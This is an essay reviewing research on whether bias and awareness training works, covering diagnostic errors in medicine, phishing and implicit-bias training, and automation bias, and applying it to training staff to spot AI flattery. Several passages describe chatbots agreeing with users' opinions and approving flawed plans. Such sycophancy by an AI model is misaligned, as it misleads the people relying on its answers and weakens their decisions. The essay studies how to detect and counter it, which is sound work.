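Anyone who teaches people to spot bias assumes that an informed person can tell when it is present. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* with 37 physicians, all members of a society devoted to improving diagnosis. Each physician read eight accounts of how a doctor had worked through an ambiguous case, and used a checklist to mark the biases they saw. Half the cases had an ending that implied the doctor's diagnosis was right, and the other half had one that implied it was wrong.

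The physicians did not agree about which biases were present. Their agreement on individual biases scored between 0.000 and 0.044, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They reported an average of 1.75 biases when the case's ending made the diagnosis seem right and 3.45 when it made the diagnosis seem wrong. They showed this hindsight bias despite having a special interest in avoiding such errors.

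The test was hard because the cases were ambiguous and the researchers hadn't planted a particular bias in each for the physicians to find. People might agree much more about a blatant example. But real cases are often ambiguous too, and the effect of the ending doesn't depend on whether there was a correct answer.

These results cast doubt on a popular kind of lesson, in which trainees look back at their own mistakes and name the biases responsible. *A Resident Morbidity and Mortality Conference Curriculum* reports that all 24 residents on one such course identified biases in cases they presented, with an average of 3.7 per case and a range of one to eight. Nobody had an independent way to check these answers. If the residents were like the physicians in the other study, those who knew that a case had gone badly would have found biases in it whether or not there were any.

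A course on AI flattery could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose a trainer shows staff a transcript in which a chatbot approved a plan that later failed, and asks them to find the flattery. They will find plenty, but they might find just as much in a transcript where the chatbot approved a good plan for good reasons. Researchers disagree about which behaviours count as sycophancy, so the trainer can't rely on expert opinion alone to mark the answers.

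Trainers can test for AI flattery in a way they can't test for bias in a doctor's head. They can put the same question to the model several times, with and without the user's opinion, and see whether the answer changes. Exercises built on this test would have answers that don't depend on anyone's impression. They should also include correct replies that agree with the user, and trainees should commit to a judgment before they learn the outcome.

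### Teaching the diseases instead

In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) tried to reduce this bias in 91 internal medicine residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals without teaching them about it. They reasoned that a doctor who firmly knows which findings separate two similar diseases will notice those findings even when the wrong disease comes to mind first.

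The training took two hours. Half the residents worked on diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea and half on diseases that cause jaundice. For each written case, they followed the same procedure:

1. Give the most likely diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those that should be present but aren't.
3. Do the same for each alternative diagnosis, and rate how likely each one is.
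4. Pick out the findings that belong to only one of the diagnoses.
5. Compare the result with a table completed by experts, and mark what they had missed.

A week later, the residents took part in what they thought were two separate studies. In the first, they judged whether the diagnoses given for some cases were plausible. One case was either inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea, or viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice, and was included to put that disease in their minds. In the second, they diagnosed six new cases. Three resembled inflammatory bowel disease and three hepatitis, but all six were something else. Two specialists scored each answer as 1 for correct, 0.5 for partly correct or 0 for wrong.

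| Diseases in the test cases | Resident had just seen a lookalike | Resident had not |
|---|---|---|
| Covered in the resident's training | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Not covered | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Among residents who had just seen a lookalike, those whose training covered the diseases scored 0.16 higher (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.27) and gave the lookalike as their diagnosis half as often. They were tested a week after the training, without any reminder or instruction, so this is better evidence than exists for most short lessons.

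Mamede and colleagues conclude that the training protected residents against bias. That is plausible, but the table shows more clearly that it taught them to diagnose certain diseases. Every resident had trained on one of the two groups of diseases, and they did better on that group. The training may also have made them harder to mislead about those diseases. The lookalike lowered their scores by 0.12 points on diseases they hadn't trained on and by only 0.01 on those they had, but the difference between these two drops could be due to chance (p = 0.17).

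The training was meant to help only with the diseases it covered, so practising on jaundice wasn't supposed to help with diarrhoea. The residents with the low score of 0.24 had done the same exercise on the other group of diseases. The researchers compare the training to a vaccine, which works against one disease and may need several doses. Even residents trained on the relevant diseases scored only about 0.4 on these deliberately difficult cases, and nobody tested them with real patients.

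A second experiment looked at knowledge that doctors already had. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, used a similar set-up with 62 medical residents in the Netherlands, then tested how quickly and accurately they could match findings to diseases. On the four cases where a lookalike disease might mislead them, the more knowledgeable half wrongly diagnosed the lookalike an average of 0.35 times, compared with 0.97 times for the less knowledgeable half. On the other four cases, the two halves made this mistake about equally often.

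The two halves had similar experience and spent almost the same time on each misleading case, about 80 seconds, so the better-informed residents don't seem to have resisted the bias by thinking longer. Since the researchers measured knowledge rather than assigning it, the two halves may also have differed in other ways.

### Bias or missing knowledge

These experiments are part of a long dispute about why doctors make mistakes. Croskerry and others mainly blame biased thinking. Sherbino, Mamede and several of their co-authors think Croskerry's side greatly underestimates the role of missing knowledge.

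Supporters of the first view can point to investigations of real errors, such as a review of 100 diagnostic errors in hospitals cited by Mamede and colleagues. Its investigators attributed only about 3% to a lack of knowledge and most of the rest to faulty reasoning. But they knew how each case had ended, which may have influenced their judgment. The two causes are also hard to separate. In one type of error from the review, a doctor diagnoses sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in a patient whose high white-cell count is linked to a bone-marrow disorder. An investigator may say that the doctor relied too heavily on the count, but a doctor who didn't know that the disorder can come with a high count had no reason to rely on it less.

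The other side also argues that slowing down would help if hasty intuition were the main problem, but in several experiments instructions to be careful and thorough made no difference. In earlier research that Sherbino and colleagues describe, candidates for a Canadian medical licence were more often right when they answered quickly. That is weaker evidence than it may seem, because people answer easy questions both quickly and correctly.

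Croskerry and those who share his view reply that experiments leave out what makes real diagnosis difficult. Croskerry and Campbell (2021) argue in *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure* that experiments interfere with the context in which doctors decide, so they analysed 30 real emergency cases instead. *Teaching critical thinking* (2019) argues for explicit lessons on bias and describes the existing trials as mixed and limited by their methods. The criticism of the trials is fair, but hindsight bias is at its worst when analysts examine known failures in depth.

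So investigations of real cases can't establish what caused an error, and it isn't possible to tell from the experiments how often each cause leads to errors in hospitals. For anyone planning a course, though, the cause matters less than whether the teaching works, because lessons about bias could fail to prevent diagnostic errors even if bias causes most of them.

The evidence favours remedies that draw on medical knowledge. In one direct comparison, a checklist of questions about flawed thinking brought no significant benefit, while a list of possible diagnoses for the case improved accuracy. Guided reflection, in which doctors list the evidence for and against each diagnosis as they work, has improved diagnosis, with an average effect size of 0.38. But its benefit seems to depend on what the doctor already knows. In one experiment, it helped medical students only with simple cases and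 residents only with complex ones. The residents could solve the simple cases without it.

People also have to realise they need to reflect. In another experiment, residents could revisit their first diagnoses. About half of these were wrong, but the residents changed only 8% of the wrong ones.

### Research since 2025

Recent publications haven't settled the dispute, though teaching materials still tend to favour the bias account. In *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, a 2025 lecture for emergency medicine residents, Ginsburg attributes medical errors largely to faulty thinking rather than lack of knowledge, and calls the research on bias training mixed but favourable overall. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences*, a guide from January 2026, takes a similar view and cites an experiment by Chew and colleagues in which final-year students who had learned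 about biases did better on five cases with common biases built in. As in the bipolar trial, the test cases closely matched the lesson.

Reviewers are more cautious. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that biases and knowledge gaps contribute about equally to wrong diagnoses, and that debiasing alone has had inconsistent benefits. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a 2025 review of research on ambulance and helicopter medicine, found that education and training were the most commonly proposed remedies, but found no evidence on whether they worked.

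Two new studies give some support to the idea that thinking habits matter. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 58 students cases with distracting details and attributed the resulting errors to stopping the search too soon. *Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback* (2026) analysed 12,400 simulated cases completed by 1,066 students, who got about a fifth of them wrong. Students spent an average of 9.0 minutes on the patient's history in cases they got right and 6.2 minutes in cases they got wrong. But students who read more carefully may simply be better students, and neither study shows that teaching the others about bias would have made them more careful. No randomised trial has yet shown that doctors who learn about bias go on to make fewer errors with real patients.

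### What an operator would need to know

Operators face a similar problem, although the medical experiments didn't involve flattery. A chatbot that agrees with an operator's first guess puts a plausible answer in front of them, much as the hepatitis case did for the residents. Suppose an operator in an accounts department suspects that an invoice is a duplicate, and the AI system agrees. A duplicate and a second instalment can show the same supplier and amount, but only the instalment will match an unpaid line on the purchase order. An operator who knows this can check the answer in a minute, whether or not the system was flattering them.

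An operator who knows only that AI systems tend to agree with people has less to go on. They can doubt the answer and still not know whether to pay the invoice. They may end up like the McMaster students, who looked for a second diagnosis but couldn't tell whether there was one. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*. Medical students early in their training gained most from AI where their own diagnoses were weakest, but they couldn't reliably tell when its influence was helpful and when it was harmful.

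An employer could adapt the Brazilian exercise fairly directly. Staff would work through pairs of AI outputs that look alike, one sound and one flawed, list the details that separate them, and compare their lists with an expert's. The training would have to cover each type of decision separately, which would make it more expensive than a general talk about flattery. It would help only where such details exist. Someone who asks a chatbot whether they treated a colleague fairly has no document to check and would need to hear the colleague's side.

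## Phishing and implicit-bias training in the workplace

The medical trials were mostly small and tested doctors on written cases. Employers have given whole workforces two other kinds of awareness training, and researchers have checked what staff did at work afterwards. Phishing training teaches people to recognise fraudulent emails that try to get them to click a link or hand over a password. Implicit-bias training teaches them about prejudices they may hold without knowing it. Phishing is the closer parallel to AI flattery, because staff have to notice a misleading message while they are busy with something else.

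### Eight months of fake emails

Many employers test their staff by sending them fake phishing emails. Anyone who clicks the link sees a web page that explains the test and gives a short lesson. Security specialists call this embedded training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reported a randomised trial of it with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system.

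During 2023, each employee received one fake phishing email a month for eight months, drawn from a set of ten. A fifth of the staff saw only an error page when they clicked. The others saw one of four lessons. Each lesson offered either tips to read or questions to answer, and covered either phishing in general or the email the person had just fallen for. The click rates below are simple averages of the published rates for the ten emails.

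| What employees saw after clicking | Average click rate | Lessons finished |
|---|---|---|
| Error page, no lesson | 13.8% | – |
| General tips | 12.2% | 32.6% |
| General questions | 11.9% | 15.6% |
| Tips about the email | 12.0% | 24.2% |
| Questions about the email | 12.1% | 23.5% |

Overall, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained one. This difference was statistically significant but much smaller than the differences between emails: 1.8% of people clicked on a notice about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. By the end of the study, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

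The 1.7 points measure the effect of the whole programme, not of reading a lesson. Only people who click see a lesson, so after the first month about nine in ten of the "trained" employees had received no training. Those who saw a lesson mostly ignored it. More than half of the visits ended within ten seconds, and people finished only 24% of the lessons, which came to roughly one for every four people in the trained groups over eight months. The trial is strong evidence that embedded training does little as employers usually run it, but weaker evidence about what a lesson could do if people read it.

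No training format did consistently better than the others, and a difference appeared only among people who had finished a lesson. People who had finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later phishing email than people who had received interactive lessons but finished none. Finishing a lesson made up of tips brought no such benefit, and each additional tips lesson a person finished was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking.

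Ho and colleagues take this as some evidence that interactive lessons teach people something. They argue that if careful people were simply more likely to finish lessons, those who finished the tips should have done better too. But people could finish the tips just by reaching a button at the bottom of the page, while an interactive lesson required them to answer every question. The questions may therefore have filtered out less careful people, and the researchers accept that self-selection could explain the result.

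The hospital also required everyone to take an online security course each year, with videos and quizzes. Employees who had taken it within the past month clicked on phishing links about as often as those who were overdue to repeat it. Since everyone had to take the course, this comparison can't show how untrained employees would have done. But if the course gave protection that faded over the year, the recently trained employees should have clicked less often.

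Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied lessons that staff had to complete before they were sent a fake phishing email. They randomly assigned employees of an American financial technology firm to videos with a quiz, the same videos followed by interactive exercises, or no training until after the study. Each of the 12,511 people in the analysis received one fake email within three months of the training. Neither course significantly reduced clicks or increased reports of the email.

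The untrained group had only 462 people, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one in San Diego. The comparison between the two courses is more informative because each group had about 6,000 people. The researchers would probably have detected a two-percentage-point advantage for the interactive exercises, but they found no significant advantage. That makes it less likely that San Diego's interactive lessons would have worked well if everyone had finished them.

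### Lessons that may have backfired

In one large trial, employees in the group given phishing training did worse than those in the group without it. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large logistics, finance and transport company for 15 months and sent each of them eight fake phishing emails. Half were assigned to a group that saw a training page whenever they took a dangerous action, such as entering a password. That group clicked on about 6.1% of the emails (3,593 clicks), compared with about 5.2% (3,087 clicks) in the other group. The training group also took more dangerous actions, 2,730 compared with 2,155.

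A false sense of security may explain this. In a survey afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the training page said seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought a security system had just stopped a real attack. Only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the survey, so this explanation is tentative. But in interviews for a later study, an employee described mistaking the page for something the IT department had built to protect staff.

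Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, found a similar pattern in the records of 19,341 university staff who received up to 17 fake emails between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. Much of that gap is because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

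Everyone who clicked was sent to a lesson, so Hydari and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the lesson from that of the click, but they could compare different training pages. The increase largely disappeared after pages that appealed to emotion or clearly urged people to report suspicious mail, and was slightly larger after pages that pointed out the clues in the fake email. Each of the 17 emails had its own page, so other differences between them could explain this result. The increase was also larger when the next email used similar persuasive tactics, even though a lesson about the previous email should help most there.

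The evidence of harm is therefore suggestive, and the San Diego trial found a small benefit. Together, these studies suggest that a lesson after a failed test has an effect close to zero, and that whether it helps or harms slightly may depend on the wording of the page and what employees think it means.

### A reminder more than a lesson

Where embedded training does help, people may be responding to the reminder. For *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues sent three fake emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. Some employees who entered their details on the fake website saw a lesson immediately, while others got an email about it the next morning. Another group got no lesson after a first failure. Instead, they got an email, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. The control group got no follow-up.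 The table covers people who fell for at least one of the emails.

| What followed a failure | Fell for two emails | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| A lesson immediately | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| A lesson the next day | 13.7% | 0.0% |
| A warning instead of a lesson | 14.0% | 1.5% |

The warning worked about as well as the lessons. In interviews, almost all the employees who remembered the training page said they hadn't gone through it, often because they were short of time. The few who had read it said they already knew its contents, although they had fallen for the emails. Lain and colleagues conclude that people fail these tests more from inattention than from ignorance, and that the benefit comes from being reminded of the threat.

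That is plausible, but the evidence comes from few people. The percentages imply that about ten of the 127 people in the control group fell for all three emails, compared with one of the 151 who got an immediate lesson. The warning was also more than a reminder, because it came with a threat of extra work and a notice to the person's manager. Six weeks is too short to show how long the alertness lasts. Lain and colleagues cite earlier estimates of about 10 to 30 days.

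### The best case for phishing training

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Informing, simulating experience, or both* (Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues, 2019), an experiment with 10,929 employees at the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs. One group received three emails with illustrated advice on what phishing is, how to recognise it and what to do about it. A second group received a fake phishing email and, later that day, a message explaining that it was fake. A third group received both, and a control group received neither. All four groups then received a new fake phishing email, 12 days after the last advice email and 40 days after the first fake.

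In the control group, 22% of employees entered their password. The rate was 16% among those who had received advice, 14% among those who had received the earlier fake phishing email and 13% among those who had received both. The fake email alone was therefore associated with a fall of about a third, a far better result than the one in San Diego.

One likely reason is that the ministry sent the advice or the explanation to everyone in the group, whether or not they had clicked. The test also came fairly soon and used a single email that closely resembled the earlier fake, so the experiment shows only near transfer over a few weeks. The result also supports the idea that much of the benefit of training comes from reminders. The message after the first fake contained no advice on recognising phishing, yet the employees who received it did at least as well as those who had been taught the signs.

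Companies that sell training report much larger gains. The training firm KnowBe4 reports that the share of staff likely to fall for an attack dropped from about a third to 19% after three months, according to ITPro's *Employee phishing training is working*. KnowBe4 also supplied the annual course in San Diego, where having taken it recently made no detectable difference. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a 52% fall over six to eight months at an organisation with more than 1,300 employees.

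These figures compare the same staff over time, so they could reflect easier emails or other changes. If an employer in San Diego had tested staff with the vacation notice in January and the password notice in June, clicks would have fallen by more than 90% even if no one had learned anything. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* found low susceptibility during the summer holidays, when people ignored many of the emails or opened them only after they got back.

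*Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) pooled 69 studies of general security training. The average effect was 1.02 on knowledge, attitudes and other things that might predict behaviour, but only 0.36 on behaviour itself. Prümmer told Cybersecurity Dive that trainers have become "extremely good at changing these precursors to behaviour", but not the behaviour. The claim about behaviour is less certain than it sounds, because the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.80, which includes both no effect and a large one. The review does show fairly clearly that an employer can't infer safer behaviour from better quiz scores.

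### Warnings and reports from colleagues

The company in the 15-month study also tried two measures that don't depend on staff remembering a lesson. A third of the employees saw a short warning at the top of every fake email, and another third saw a longer one that listed what looked suspicious. These groups clicked 1,427 and 1,289 times, compared with 3,964 times in the group without warnings. The warnings cut clicks by about two-thirds, and the longer one did not work significantly better than the short one.

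The experimental result probably overstates the effect warnings would have in ordinary use. The warnings appeared only on the fake emails, so they were always right, and some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. A real filter sometimes flags genuine mail, and people who see many false warnings may stop paying attention to them.

The company also added a button for reporting suspicious emails, and staff kept using it throughout the 15 months. Around 10% of the reports of fake emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if 100 people in a company of 1,000 received the same phishing email, at least one would probably report it within five minutes. In the last five months of the study, reports from staff exposed 252 real phishing campaigns.

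Of 7,191 reported emails that weren't part of the experiment, 3,531 were harmless and another 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters. These false alarms created little work for the company, because software sorted the reports and left the IT department only about one and a half emails a day to check by hand. A company can therefore benefit from its most alert employees even if training does little for the rest.

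### Implicit-bias training

The usual test of implicit bias is a timed sorting task, which measures, for example, whether people are quicker to pair pleasant words with white faces than with black ones. In *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences: II* (2016), Calvin Lai and colleagues tested nine brief exercises to reduce implicit bias on 6,321 people. All nine changed scores immediately, but none had a detectable effect several hours to several days later.

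Even a lasting change in implicit-bias scores might not change behaviour much. In *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (2019), Patrick Forscher and colleagues pooled 492 studies with 87,418 participants. They found that the procedures could change implicit scores, usually by a small amount, but found little evidence that this changed behaviour. Most of the studies used a single short session, so the analysis is weaker evidence about longer programmes.

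In *The Mixed Effects of Online Diversity Training* (2019), Edward Chang, Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested a short online course on 3,016 employees of a global organisation. They compared it with a course on another subject and tracked attitudes and workplace decisions for up to 20 weeks. Among groups that had been less supportive of women, the course improved attitudes but didn't change behaviour. The limited changes in behaviour came from groups that already strongly supported women. A course on AI flattery could likewise change the behaviour only of people who were already careful.

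The largest field test of bias training took place in the New York City Police Department, which gave patrol officers a one-day course on implicit bias and ways to manage it between May 2018 and April 2019. Evaluators surveyed officers on the day of the course, before the training on some days and after it on others. *The Impacts of Implicit Bias Awareness Training in the NYPD* (Worden, McLean and colleagues, 2020) reports that the course had a moderate effect on knowledge and a fairly small one on attitudes, partly because most officers already saw discrimination as a problem. About 70% said they understood implicit bias better.

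Officers had forgotten some of what they learned when they were surveyed again 2 to 13 months after the course. In the survey, 42% said they hadn't tried to apply the training in the previous month, 31% said they had sometimes tried, and 27% said they had often tried.

*Implicit Bias Training for Police* (Worden, Najdowski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the course changed policing. The evaluators had the department train its commands in random order, so that those still waiting could serve as a comparison. They used police records on 14,471 officers to see whether stops, arrests, summonses, frisks, searches and uses of force became less likely to involve Black or Hispanic people relative to white people. None of the estimated effects was statistically significant. The accepted manuscript reports no evidence of an effect on behaviour, while the published abstract mentions "isolated and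 weak evidence".

Robert Worden, who led the evaluation, calls the finding a null result, which neither proves nor disproves that the training works (WCLK, 2020). Other influences on whom officers stop could easily obscure the effect of one day's training. The disparities may also have causes other than implicit bias, in which case even an excellent course wouldn't reduce them.

Officers elsewhere have also responded well to such courses. *The Impact of Implicit Bias-Oriented Diversity Training on Police Officers' Beliefs* (Lai and Lisnek, 2023), a study of 3,764 people, found that a day-long course immediately increased knowledge of bias and concern about it. One officer wrote that it had "opened my eyes", according to Route Fifty's *Bias Trainings for Police Don't Change Behavior* (2023). The evaluation relied on surveys of officers, so it is better evidence of what they thought of the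 course than of how they behaved afterwards. In New York, officers' approval of the training was a poor guide to its measurable effect on policing.

### How close the parallel is

Someone who recognises a phishing email can delete or report it without losing anything, because the whole email is fraudulent. A flattering answer may still contain useful advice, so the user has to keep the sound parts and correct the rest, which is harder than deciding whether to click.

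False alarms also waste more time with AI answers than with phishing. Reporting a harmless email takes a few seconds, and the Dutch ministry told staff to report anything doubtful. An operator who wrongly doubts a sound answer may have to redo the work. The phishing trials mostly measured responses to fake emails, not whether trained staff also began ignoring genuine ones, so they can't show whether staff got better at telling the two apart or just became more suspicious of all emails.

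Phishing emails often create urgency or threat, which staff can learn to treat as a sign of danger. Flattery is pleasant and gives people no reason to pause. But two of the most successful phishing emails in San Diego were routine-looking notices about vacations and the dress code. People may be easy to mislead when a message looks ordinary and concerns them personally, as a chatbot's comments on their own work usually do.

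Baillon and colleagues point out that many phishing victims never discover their mistake, or discover it too late. But an employer who sends a fake email knows it is fake and can tell staff straight away. By contrast, when an AI system approves an operator's plan, there may be no one who knows whether the approval was deserved. The plan may fail for other reasons, or succeed despite a flaw the system should have mentioned.

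Colleagues can protect each other from phishing more easily than from flattery. A phishing campaign sends much the same email to many people, so one alert employee can warn the others. A chatbot's flattering answer responds to one person's question and opinion, and usually no one else sees it.

Reminders may also work less well against AI flattery than against phishing. Phishing emails are a small part of most people's mail, and failing a phishing test can make someone more careful for a few weeks. Chatbots routinely agree with users, so an operator would have to stay alert all day and would often find that the system was right to agree.

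In one respect, AI flattery is more like implicit bias than phishing. One agreeable answer rarely shows whether a chatbot is flattering the user, just as a single police stop rarely shows whether the officer was biased, so the New York evaluators needed the records of thousands of officers.

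## Training operators to check automated advice

Research on automation is closer to the problem of AI flattery than research on phishing or implicit-bias courses, because it studies workers who depend on a machine that is usually right and have to notice when it isn't. Psychologists have tested training for this in simulated cockpits and control rooms, and more recently with chatbots. Some of this training has worked, but mostly against one kind of error.

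### Following wrong advice and missing silent failures

Automation bias means relying on a machine when other available evidence shows it is wrong. An operator who follows the machine's wrong advice makes a commission error, and one who misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm makes an omission error.

Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. They also pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and displayed what to do. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

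Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction six times. The table shows how many events the students handled correctly on average. The middle row is the last row minus the first.

| Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 that the aid got wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. They made these errors even though they overestimated how often the aid failed to announce events, guessing about 19% when the true figure was 6%.

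The aid still did more good than harm because it was right so often. At the rates in the table, students would have done better without it only if it had been wrong more than about one time in five, assuming they kept using it the same way. Training students to ignore it would have made them worse at the job.

### Explaining the errors to people

In a second experiment, Skitka gave 144 students the aid and tried several ways of making them more careful. Half the crews were single students and half were pairs. Skitka told some students only that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and told others that they must. A third group also had to check every instruction, but first learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what the two errors were, and how to avoid them. For half the crews, the word "Verify" also appeared with each instruction.

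The explanation reduced commission errors. Crews who heard it followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for crews who were only ordered to check and 3.84 for crews given ordinary instructions. The difference between the explanation and ordinary instructions is an effect size of about 0.75, which is large for an explanation given before a simulated flight. Skitka reports that the explanation also did significantly better than the order to check, but judging by the published averages and spreads, that smaller difference could be due to chance.

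Nothing reduced omission errors, and crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events whatever their instructions. The "Verify" prompts made no difference to either type of error, perhaps because they appeared with every instruction, so crews couldn't use them to tell which ones to doubt. By contrast, the email warnings that cut phishing clicks by two-thirds appeared only on fake emails.

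Adding a second crew member didn't help either. The co-pilots shared responsibility for spotting problems, but they also had a sheet of multiplication exercises to do, so they weren't free to watch the screen. Most colleagues who check someone else's work probably have other tasks to do as well. A companion experiment with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reported in a 2000 journal article that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. In its 2001 account of experiments with students and pilots, however, the group reported that such training reduced omission errors in students. The detailed figures in the NASA report fit the 2000 article better. Neither publication reported that the training reduced both types of error.

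The students took the test straight after the explanation, so the experiment didn't measure how long the benefit lasts. Skitka also reported only the errors, not whether the trained crews ignored more of the aid's correct instructions. The risk of ignoring correct instructions was small in this simulator because anyone in doubt could look at a gauge that was always right, whereas someone reading a chatbot's summary of a contract can check it only by reading the contract.

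### Experiencing failures in training

Psychologists in Berlin tried letting trainees experience an automated aid's failures instead of only hearing about them. The trainees ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, the aid raised an alarm, gave a diagnosis and listed the repair steps. Before ordering the repair, trainees could check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

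In the group's first experiment, by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, all 24 participants knew that the aid might fail, but only some of them saw it give false diagnoses during training. Those who did later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned, but seeing the failures did not reduce the number of people who accepted a wrong diagnosis. The people who accepted one tended to be those who checked least, which suggests that more checking would help, but this is a correlation in a small group.

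*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports a companion experiment with another 24 engineering students, one of whom was later excluded. This time the aid's failures in training were missed alarms. All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid then gave no alarm for two of the ten faults in training, and an experimenter gave them feedback on the faults they had detected.

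The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% (probably eight of ten) also missed that fault, compared with 18% (probably two of eleven) of those who had experienced missed alarms. The groups were tiny, but chance does not easily explain a difference this large.

When the aid missed another fault shortly afterwards, the two groups did about equally well, with 22% and 18% overlooking it. By then, those who had only heard the warning had also experienced a failure. They seem to have learned from it what they hadn't learned from the warning, but operators at work would have to wait for the first real accident to learn this way.

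At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Across both groups, 74% of the students accepted it and ordered the wrong repair. Experiencing missed alarms had made students look at the readings more often when no alarm was showing, but it hadn't made them check diagnoses more carefully. Both groups looked up about 60% of the readings needed to check a diagnosis. In the first experiment, by contrast, false diagnoses in training had made participants better at checking diagnoses but not at monitoring the readings between alarms.

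Bahner and colleagues conclude that people learn which function of an aid is unreliable, without losing trust in the rest of it. This avoids general suspicion of the aid, but it also means that trainers have to stage each kind of failure they want people to catch.

### Why skilled people still make these errors

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that automation bias affects beginners and experts, individuals and teams, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They also found that complacency, meaning too little monitoring of a machine, doesn't go away with simple practice.

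They attribute complacency to divided attention, since it appears when people have several things to do at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one. Telling people to check doesn't give them more time to do it. An expert knows better than a beginner what a gauge should show, but has to look at the gauge to use that knowledge, and has little reason to look when the machine is reliable.

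People can look up the right information and still accept wrong advice. Among the Berlin students who accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis, one in five had looked up every reading needed to disprove it. They may have glanced at the numbers without working out what they meant, or noticed the conflict and trusted the aid anyway. An employer who recorded only whether staff had opened the right documents would have counted these students as careful.

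"Cannot be prevented" here means that training did not eliminate the errors, though it did reduce them. Skitka's explanation cut commission errors by about a third, but crews still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions with accurate gauges in front of them. Experience of missed alarms kept most of the Berlin trainees from overlooking the first silent failure.

### Doctors who had taken an AI course

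The aids in these simulators gave brief instructions about a few known events. A chatbot can also produce an argument for its advice, and AI literacy courses have become a common response to the risk that people will believe it. AI literacy usually means knowing how such systems work, where they fail and how to use and evaluate them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course of this kind. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or conventional sources. The researchers randomly chose half the doctors to get ChatGPT recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

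Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the flawed set. These averages include the three cases where both groups got good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the three cases with flawed advice was about twice as large, or some 28 points for reasoning.

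The trial shows that doctors remain vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of training, which is more than most employers would provide. It can't show how much the training helped, because every doctor had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points or more.

The study also had no group without AI, which makes the 14-point gap hard to interpret. Even a doctor who spotted and ignored every error would have had less help in three cases than a doctor whose advice was always right. Some of the gap may therefore come from lacking good advice rather than believing bad advice. Qazi and colleagues attribute the gap to automation bias, which probably explains much of it, but their comparison can't separate the two effects.

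### Four minutes of reading

A small Estonian trial did include people without the training. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One described ChatGPT in general terms. The other also explained how it works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the longer text.

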